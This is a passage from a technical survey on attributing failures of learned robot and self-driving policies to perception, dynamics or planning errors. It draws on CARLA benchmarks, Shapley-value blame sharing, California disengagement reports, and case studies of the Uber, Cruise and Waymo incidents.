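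Training with a perturbation can improve real performance even if that perturbation never occurs on the real robot. When Jin and colleagues moved the simulated camera at every step instead of once per episode, average real success rose from 20.8% to 26.7%, although the real camera stayed still during each trial. In another experiment, they trained a modified policy further by reinforcement learning in simulation without randomization. Its real success rate rose from 5.6% to 33.4%, nearly as high as supervised training reached with all five variations. Much of the apparent lack of robustness may therefore come from policies not having learned the task well enough.

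To test how much realistic physics matters, researchers trained policies in a simulator with distorted gravity, friction and bounciness. Realistic physics improved performance on physical robots, but less than realistic images did. That ranking depends on how much the researchers distorted the physics and the images, and it may not hold for tasks such as throwing or pouring.

Many robots have more than one camera, so a policy can seem robust to a moved scene camera when it is relying on another camera whose view has not changed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a real robot's policy on demonstrations filmed from several positions at once and tests it from a position not used in training. It blanks out the robot's wrist camera throughout so that the policy cannot rely on that view.

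Neither of these hardware studies varied how the arm carries out its commands. In the simulation study *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that extra training on visual changes raised a policy's success rate from 70% to 87% when the scene camera was turned, but left it at about 67% when a calibration fault rotated the direction of every movement. A laboratory that tests its robot only under new lighting and camera angles could easily miss such a fault.

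## Attributing a failure by replacing one component at a time

Ablations on physical robots show which protections help a policy on average, but not why a particular run failed. In a simulator, researchers can rerun the same episode with one error removed. If a simulated car hit a parked lorry in the original run but stops in time when given the lorry's true position, the crash would not have happened without the perception error.

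### Rerunning a failed episode

The full test takes five steps:

1. Record the failed run, including the random numbers and the policy's memory, and check that an unchanged rerun fails in the same way.
2. Choose a restart time before the failure.
3. Rerun from there with the true state in place of the perception system's output.
4. Restore the original perception, and rerun with the correct dynamics or the correct forecast of other road users.
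5. Rerun with both corrections.

Researchers must be able to save and restore the simulator's complete state and to insert the true state, such as a list of detected objects, into the driving software. A network that turns pixels directly into steering has no place to insert it. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one at a time from scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and relies on full control over the scene to keep everything else the same.

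The result depends on the restart time. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts one minimum reaction time before the failure, because an earlier restart could change the whole run. But if the sensor missed a lorry three seconds before the crash, correcting only the last second may not prevent it.

"Correct dynamics" is also ambiguous, since researchers can either give the planner an accurate model of an icy road or replace the ice with the dry road it expects. Replacing the ice exaggerates the harm done by the wrong model, because a dry road also prevents crashes that no planner could have avoided on ice. Supplying the true state can similarly exaggerate the harm done by perception errors, since it may include a pedestrian hidden from every camera by a van.

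Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, carried out the true-state part of the test on a simulated cruise control that follows a lane and another car. They tested all 54 combinations of three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, and all were safe with the true state. When neural networks estimated the lane and the distance to the car ahead, 45 combinations ended in a collision or a lane departure, and the nine safe ones all had clear skies. None of the 45 failures would have happened without perception error. However, Miao and colleagues chose extreme conditions for five of the six kinds of weather, so 45 in 54 is not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

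### True state against sensors in CARLA

Most published comparisons use two different drivers instead of rerunning one. An *expert* program plans with the simulator's true state, and a neural network learns to imitate it from camera and other sensor data. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adds a third driver, a network that also imitates the expert but receives the true state. The table compares this network with PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, and TFv6, a sensor-based driver from *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025). The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. For Town13, the penalty also accounts for the distance driven.

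| Test | PDM-Lite (rules, true state) | PlanT 2.0 (learned, true state) | TFv6 (learned, sensors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive: 220 routes of about 150 m | 97.0 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| Longest6 v2: 36 routes of under 2 km on average | 73 | 74.7 | 62 |
| Town13: 20 routes of about 12 km, in a town left out of training | 58.5 | 13.4 | 4.0 |

On Town13, the sensor-based driver, TFv6, scores 54.5 points below the expert. PlanT 2.0, a learned driver with perfect perception, scores 45.1 points below the expert, so most of the gap seems to come from imperfect imitation. On Longest6 v2, PlanT 2.0 matches the expert, so the 12.7 points between it and TFv6 could be mostly due to perception errors. On Bench2Drive, TFv6 beats PlanT 2.0. These comparisons separate perception from imitation only roughly, because the two networks differ in design and training data as well as in their inputs.

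Changes in training confirm that imitation error accounts for part of the gap. TFv5, the predecessor of TFv6, scored 22.5 on Longest6 v2. Nguyen and colleagues retrained it on demonstrations from an expert that reacts only to what the student's sensors can show and drives more cautiously when visibility is poor. The score rose to 34.1, and changes to how the network receives its route raised it to 42.1. None of these changes added sensors, so attributing the whole gap between TFv5's original score and the expert's 73 to perception would have overstated perception's share by nearly 20 points. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), further training of SimLingo, a camera-based driver, doubled its score on the same routes from 22 to 44. Adding laser and radar sensors to the cameras also helped, raising the score of one version of TFv6 from 43 to 54.

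The size of the gap also depends on whether researchers score whole routes or single traffic scenarios. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight systems under the same CARLA rules. Over whole routes, PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite, which received the true state, scored 75.1 and 72.0, while TF++ (another name for TFv5) scored 53.6. On single traffic scenarios, TF++ scored 55.9 and the other two about 53. Two other planners that received the true state scored 20.4 and 27.6 over whole routes, well below TF++.

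Some failures would remain after both replacements. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site into the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones behind a construction sign, it did not react to the sign. PlanT 2.0 had the correct positions and the car responded normally, so these are errors in the policy, caused by training data with too little variety.

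### Perception errors that change a plan

A detector can make many mistakes that have no effect on driving. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) therefore run a planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones. They then measure the KL divergence between the two predicted distributions of the car's future positions. By this measure, missing a vehicle matters more if it is close or moving fast. In scenes where this measure disagreed with a standard detection score, people agreed with the planner-based measure 79% of the time.

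More accurate detection does not always improve the decision. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, fed a braking controller the output of one detector at two image resolutions. The higher resolution changed the controller's loss, a measure of braking too little or too much, on only 273 of 3,376 frames, and increased it on 40% of those. In one frame, the detector found a bus beside the road only at the higher resolution, but the system misjudged the bus's position and the car braked hard unnecessarily. When the test used the true positions of matched objects, most of the harm came from new false detections, and most of the benefit came from detecting objects that mattered for braking.

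The same error can also matter to one planner and not to another. On another dataset, the change in resolution altered the safety loss of a planner called PDM-Closed in 45 of 1,440 situations, but altered the safety loss of a simpler car-following rule in only 5. Engineers therefore need to include the planner when they measure how much a perception error matters. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) even finds errors that score well on common perception metrics but make planners break driving rules.

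### Replacing the planner or the forecast

Another option is to keep the perception and replace the planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with UniAD, a network that detects objects, forecasts their movement and plans a path. In a photorealistic simulator, UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. On those same routes, using the same detections and forecasts, the best of sixteen textbook planners finished 31, hit a car on 131, and did neither on the other 20.

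Look attributes the 31 crashes to the planner and leaves the 131 undetermined, because the study did not test the planners on true object positions. A better planner was enough to prevent the 31 crashes, but accurate perception might have been enough too, so attributing them to the planner is less clear-cut than it seems.

The new planner did not help against cars that steered towards the vehicle. It scored 12.9, and UniAD's planner scored 13.9. UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn, so both planners relied on a wrong prediction. An obvious next test would be to give both planners the other car's actual path.

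A traffic log contains the actual path of each car, so that path is easy to supply. But the other cars in a log cannot react to a plan that differs from the original drive. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) finds a large discrepancy between forecast accuracy on fixed logs and driving performance, and attributes it largely to these missing reactions. The effect can reverse a ranking of planners. Look collects scores from a set of hard scenes where every planner received the true positions of other vehicles. PDM-Closed scored 65.1 with replayed traffic and 75.2 with traffic that reacts, while Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scored 76.0 and 69.2. A log-replay test can therefore attribute a collision to the forecast when a real driver would have avoided it by braking.

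### Object poses and images in manipulation

Robot manipulation allows a cleaner comparison when the policy takes an object's pose (its position and orientation) as an input. For example, the robot hand of Andrychowicz and colleagues could receive the block's pose from motion capture or from cameras. In the same pairwise comparison of trials used for the hand's ablations, motion capture did better than cameras in 57% of pairs, which could easily happen by chance. More accurate poses made no clear difference, although ten trials of each kind may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

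A policy that acts directly on images has no pose to replace, so researchers have to train a second policy on poses. Any difference in performance between the two may then partly reflect how well each one learned, as in CARLA.

### Splitting the blame between two errors

Replacing one component at a time can assign shares of blame that don't add up to 100%. At the concrete barrier, with half a metre to spare, a sensor error of 0.3 metres and a gust that adds another 0.3 metres cause a crash only together. Correcting either one prevents it, so each receives 100% of the blame. If either error alone is enough to cause the crash, correcting only one changes nothing, so each receives 0%. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in planning, where two objects each justify hard braking, so removing either one leaves the action the same.

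The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, always divides the whole loss. It corrects the errors one after another, credits each correction with the improvement it brings at that point, and averages over all possible orders. For two errors, the share of the observation error is

½ [(loss with both − loss with dynamics error only) + (loss with observation error only − loss with neither)]

If a crash counts as 1 and a safe run as 0, the barrier gives ½ [(1 − 0) + (0 − 0)] = ½.

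| Errors left in the rerun | Both needed for the crash | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both | crash | crash |
| Observation only | safe | crash |
| Dynamics only | safe | crash |
| Neither | safe | safe |
| Blame from single replacements | 100% each | 0% each |
| Shapley share | 50% each | 50% each |

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, divide a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which they note is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of desirable properties. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares the Shapley value with several alternatives. In one test, two of the alternatives assigned no blame to anyone, while the Shapley value always distributed the full amount. However, the Shapley value requires more reruns, because every combination of errors must be run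 separately, which means eight reruns for three components and 1,024 for ten.

Two errors can each get a share of one half even when one is much larger than the other. For example, a sensor error of 0.45 metres and a gust of 0.06 metres would also cause a collision with the barrier only together, so each would get half. An engineer also can't work out from the shares what to repair, because they are the same in both columns of the table, although one repair is enough in the left-hand column and both are necessary in the right-hand column.

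Over many runs, the shares become more informative. Suppose 60 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a crash. Of those 60, 10 still crash with the true state, 20 with the correct dynamics, and none with both. If no correction causes a new crash, 20 crashes need the perception repair, 10 need the dynamics repair, and either repair would prevent the other 30. Replacing one component at a time attributes 50 crashes to perception and 40 to dynamics, which adds up to 90 because the shared 30 are counted twice. The Shapley value divides the shared 30 equally, which gives 35 and 25. An engineer who can make only one repair should still compare 50 with 40, the numbers of crashes that each repair would prevent on its own.

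### Errors that feed each other

Both methods treat the errors as separate inputs, but an observation error can put the agent in a state where its dynamics model is wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road. It can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, but its model assumes 7. If it detects a stopped lorry 60 metres ahead, it needs to brake at 3.3, so the error in the model does no harm. If it detects the lorry one second late, with 40 metres left, it needs to brake at 5. The model predicts that this is possible, but the car can only brake at 4 and hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second.

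The errors blamed for this crash depend on when the rerun starts. If it starts when the lorry is 60 metres away, correcting the dynamics cannot prevent the crash, because the car is already going too fast to stop after a late detection. If it starts a minute earlier, a planner given the road's true wetness might have slowed the car to 18 metres per second. The car would then stop with more than a metre to spare even if it detected the lorry a second late.

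Such chains are common in driving because, as *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes, each action changes the next observation. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between TFv6 and its expert to compounding errors and to the network's inability to recover after leaving the route. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), a driving system that trains with a model of its vehicle hit more stationary objects when its developers did not refit the model to the system's own driving. A model can thus be accurate on the data used to fit it but inaccurate in the states the policy reaches.

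Feedback also limits what single-frame tests of perception can show. Pham Cong and Ho examined 70 situations in which a change in detection altered PDM-Closed's safety loss over the next eight seconds of simulated driving. The single-frame test correctly predicted whether the change would help or harm in 57% of them, with a 95% interval from 41% to 73%, so it may be no better than chance.

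## Failure records of deployed vehicles and robots

Nobody can rerun a real crash with one error removed, so investigators have to reconstruct it from the vehicle's logs. Most failures are never investigated, and the only account of them is a sentence or two from the company that owns the vehicle.

Most self-driving cars combine neural networks, which detect other road users and forecast their movement, with a planner and many hand-written rules. Their records can show which false readings and wrong forecasts occur on real roads, how long these last and how one error leads to another. Few self-driving cars run a single policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the records can't show how often a learned policy overreacts to a false reading.

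### Disengagement reports in California

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each *disengagement*, an occasion when the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that test cars drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the twelve months to November 2025. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gave a total of about 4.5 million for the year before. The reports leave out simulation, private roads and other states. They also leave out driving under a deployment permit, so a company's most mature service can be missing from them.

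The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does not prescribe a list of causes. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that researchers have therefore sorted the reports in different ways. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) analyzed 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles and attributed 64% to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control. That figure combines perception errors, such as a missed pedestrian, with planning errors, such as a badly chosen lane change, so it cannot show which are more common.

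*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) found that test drivers started more than 80% of disengagements, either because they disliked a manoeuvre or as a precaution. Nobody knows what the car would have done next in those cases, so the stated cause may explain a failure that would never have happened. The main system causes were perception, localisation and mapping, planning, and control, which together cover most of the software. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) separates out disengagements that the system triggered correctly and without danger. A plain count includes these, although they are not failures in any useful sense.

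*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) required realistic scenes in which a remote operator might help a stuck car. It drew the main causes of disengagement from the reports for 2020 and 2021: object detection, lane detection, trajectory planning and path planning. Most reports contained too little detail to reconstruct the scene, so the scenes came from other publications.

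The wording of the reports is also a problem, because each company reuses its own templates. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 reports from 2023. One template describes a car that came too close to the edge of its lane and gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which could mean any cause.

Ward grouped the descriptions by their vocabulary. More than half of the reports, 3,566, fell into one group, and Ward attributed 1,926 of these to incorrect predictions that led to a poor motion plan. That is 29% of the year's reports, which suggests that forecasts are a major source of trouble, but the share may also depend on how companies word their reports. The 1,926 reports use at most 312 different descriptions, so each description appears more than six times on average. One company with many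 test cars and a template containing the word "prediction" could account for most of the total, and another company might have filed the same events under perception.

Disengagement rates, like the causes, are hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the DMV's data to show that Nuro's test cars went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. There were 103 disengagements in 2024 and 244 in 2025, too many for chance to be a plausible explanation, but harder routes, new software or more cautious drivers could explain the change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers can also disengage less often as they come to trust the car, even if it hasn't improved. Companies report the type of road for each disengagement but not how many miles they drove on each type, so nobody can calculate separate rates for freeways and city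 streets.

The California DMV has dropped the requirement for disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies will instead report malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably, vehicles that get stuck, and hard braking. The DMV proposed to define hard braking as a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Since this definition is the same for every company, the new counts should be easier to compare. The counts will be of little use for identifying causes, because a car brakes equally hard for an object that isn't there and for a cyclist whose path it misjudged.

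### Tempe, March 2018

Much better evidence comes from the few crashes that outsiders have examined second by second. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published what the car's software had computed at each moment. The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour when its radar first detected her, more than 100 metres ahead.

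| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Forecast or response | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no path across the car's lane | observation |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stands still | observation |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stands still | observation |
| 3.9 | vehicle | drives along the next lane | observation, then dynamics |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | stands still or drives along the next lane | both, by turns |
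| 2.6 | bicycle | stands still | observation |
| 2.5 | bicycle | rides along the next lane | observation, then dynamics |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stands still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round | observation |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; car holds back its brakes for one second | decision |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; car sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently | decision |

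The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. Without a history, it could not calculate the woman's speed, so it treated her as stationary. Speed is part of the state, so this was an observation error, even though the sensors located her well enough. Whenever a label lasted long enough, the software combined the new history with a typical goal for that class of object. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so when it labeled her as one of these, it forecast that she would too. A wrong forecast of another road user's motion is a dynamics error, but here it followed from the false label.

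The right label might not have saved her. The NTSB writes that the system could predict a mid-road crossing by someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, but also that its design did not account for jaywalkers. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, so that a series of positions moving across the road would look like a crossing however the object was classified.

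The decision errors came last and resulted from deliberate design choices. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, never just to make it less severe.

The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. The police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. With a brake lag of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 23 kilometres per hour instead of the actual 63.

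The car's dynamics played no part in the crash. The road was dry, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded if Uber had not switched it off during automated driving. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's walk, the system slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked, but it shows that the car's brakes were good enough to prevent the collision or make it much less severe. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

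### San Francisco, October 2023

In San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman who had been crossing the street against the signal. She had passed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car stopped after running over her, then drove on with her underneath.

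The engineering firm Exponent analysed the logs, and Cruise (2024) published Exponent's findings with a law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions about the technology.

| Seconds from impact | What happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 to −5.3 | Car speeds up while she crosses its lane, and correctly forecasts that she will leave it | decision, according to Koopman |
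| −4.8 | Car forecasts paths on which the Nissan and the woman could collide, but does not consider a collision | dynamics |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her in view of the car's cameras; car keeps its speed | dynamics and decision |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | Car repeatedly loses track of her | observation |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | none |
| −0.25 | Car detects that something occupies the road, and starts to brake | observation, because late |
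| 0 | Car hits her at 30 kilometres per hour and registers a collision on its side | observation |
| 1.8 | Car stops, then at once begins to pull over | observation and decision |
| 5.8 | Car detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others, and begins to stop | none |

Cruise's planner compared the predicted path of each road user with its own plan. It did not account for collisions between other road users, so its plans did not cover a pedestrian being thrown sideways into the car's lane. Uncertainty sets based on KL divergence similarly exclude any transition to which the nominal model assigns zero probability.

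Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, but its own figures make this doubtful. A brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, and the Nissan had struck her 2.1 seconds before that. If the car had waited until she landed in its lane, it would have needed to react instantly. Anticipating the danger earlier would therefore have helped much more than braking faster. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people take one to three seconds to respond to such a hazard.

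The dragging had different causes. At the moment of impact, the collision system's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. A map is part of the information the software receives about the state of the world, so the mislabelling counts as an observation error even though every sensor was working.

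Exponent found that the unstable classification of the woman made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated everything other than a vehicle as a person. The error in her estimated position caused the harm. In Tempe, the changing labels caused the harm even though the positions were good. Preparing for one of these perception errors would have given little protection against the other.

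Koopman also faults the decision to move at all. The car set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote operator could look at the scene, even though its recent data showed a pedestrian being hit and then disappearing. A safe rule has to allow for map errors, which are inevitable. Exponent agreed that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. The pedestrian's legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

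The car dragged her for about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. It stopped only because her body held it back, which made one wheel turn by a different amount from the others. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. The only signal that stopped the car was thus a mismatch between its expected and actual dynamics. In the racing experiments, a model of the drone's motion similarly exposed a faulty accelerometer.

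### A towed truck and later recalls

Waymo reported only a wrong forecast in the collisions that led to its February 2024 recall. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, but nobody was hurt in either collision.

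Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the lasting mismatch between the directions of the two trucks led the company's software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. A forecast based on the direction a vehicle is pointing would go wrong in this way, although Waymo does not describe the mechanism. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its filing with the US road safety regulator, covers 444 vehicles and calls the situation exceptionally rare. The company gave no answer in the field for the cause of the defect.

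By Waymo's account, this was an error about another vehicle's dynamics. It could also be classed as an observation error, with "under tow" as a hidden part of the pickup's state that the software failed to observe. Under either label, the second collision illustrates that the two cars' errors were not independent. Both ran the same software, so if one mishandled a situation, the next was likely to mishandle it too. A failure rate averaged over many miles does not show this dependence.

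Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported a similar fault in 2025. It recalled 270 vehicles after one of them in Las Vegas misjudged the movement of a car that approached slowly from the side and then stopped.

Waymo's more recent recalls are harder to classify. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) describes a recall of 3,067 vehicles after robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. The software might have missed the flashing lights (an observation error), expected the bus to pull away (a dynamics error), or detected everything correctly and applied the wrong rule (a decision error). The published accounts do not show which error occurred.

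According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo had installed new software throughout its fleet by 17 November 2025, but the regulator found that most of the reported incidents came after that date. It opened an inquiry into the remedy in November 2026. The later incidents show that the update left at least part of the problem in place. Their number does not prove that the update had no effect, because almost a year of driving had followed it and people may have been watching for violations more closely. Engineers can repair the wrong component if they have not established which one failed.

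Two further sets of recalls concern places where the ordinary rules of the road no longer applied. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs announcing the closures.

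The problem returned in the autumn. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists the incidents that led California to bar the cars from its freeways: three separately drove into restricted construction zones, and a fourth tried to pass a police car that was deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls days after the ban. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871.

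One of the November recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The cars did stop at first, so they had probably detected something unusual, and the error may lie in how the software interpreted the gesture or in what it decided afterwards. Driving into a closed lane is more ambiguous. It is an observation error if the car fails to detect a row of cones, but a policy error if the car detects them and does not treat them as meaningful, like the learned planner in CARLA that ignored a construction sign once the cones were gone.

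### Does perception dominate?

The records clearly support the common view among engineers that perception is the main weakness of self-driving vehicles only if forecasting counts as part of perception. Perception errors did great harm in Tempe and were decisive in the San Francisco dragging. But the forecast was the only fault Waymo reported in the towed-truck collisions, and a better forecast was the earliest chance to avoid the San Francisco impact. If forecasting counts as dynamics instead, neither category clearly dominates. The investigated cases are too few and too unusual to estimate the percentage of failures due to each.

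None of the three investigated cases involved a car that braked or steered less well than its software expected. One reason is that brakes and steering use feedback, which corrects many small errors in the model of the car. Another is that engineers can measure a car's braking distance on a test track, but they can't reproduce every way a pedestrian might cross a road.

Testing conditions also keep such errors out of the record. Uber's rules for Tempe excluded heavy rain, snowfall and roads with accumulated snow. The Cruise car did not exceed 31 kilometres per hour just before its crash, and at such speeds misjudging the grip adds little to the stopping distance. A company that keeps its cars off icy roads will have no crashes on ice to report, so its record is no evidence that an error in the assumed grip would be harmless there. This may soon matter more, because the California DMV's *New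 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* opens the state to self-driving heavy lorries, whose braking depends strongly on their load.

Domain randomization, a common training method in robust reinforcement learning, usually varies mass, friction and motor strength, which hardly appear in these road records. A driving policy would need training with variation in how other people behave, including behaviour that the designers consider absurd. Observation adversaries usually move each reading by a small amount, but the errors in Tempe and San Francisco were large and lasted for seconds. The vehicles misjudged what an object was, whether it was moving, or whether it was there at all, so a certificate for small sensor errors would not have covered either accident.

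### Robots that fall over

Robots that don't drive on roads have no public failure register like California's, and their records concern a different kind of failure. A car that loses track of its surroundings can usually stop, but a walking robot also has to keep its balance, so its own physics always matters.

The best-documented early failures come from the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition. Robots had to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, and cross rubble or climb stairs, while human operators directed them over a poor communications link. Many robots fell. Atkeson and colleagues collected the teams' explanations in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* and concluded that operators' mistakes had caused many of the failures. Their own team's robot earned 14 of 16 possible points over two runs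 without falling, which the team attributed partly to its efforts to catch errors by the robot and its operators.

An operator's mistake is a decision error, but the operators were also working from late and incomplete images, so a mistaken command might have been right for the scene a few seconds earlier. These robots mostly used controllers based on explicit models of their bodies, so their falls are poor evidence about learned policies. The teams' explanations have the same weakness as disengagement reports, because each team diagnosed its own failures in its own terms.

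A later record does concern a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki and colleagues (2022) trained a walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, entirely in simulation. They varied the robot's mass and the ground's friction, and also corrupted the terrain map, so the policy could learn to rely on what the robot sensed through its legs when the map was wrong. In the 2021 final of another DARPA competition, four of these robots walked more than 1,700 metres through dusty, smoky and wet tunnels and caves without falling.

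That is an impressive result for a policy with protection against both kinds of error, but 1,700 metres is a short distance for estimating how often a rare event occurs. If falls occur independently, a true rate of up to about 1.8 per kilometre is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The run also did not include a robot with only one of the protections, so it is unclear which of them kept the robots upright.
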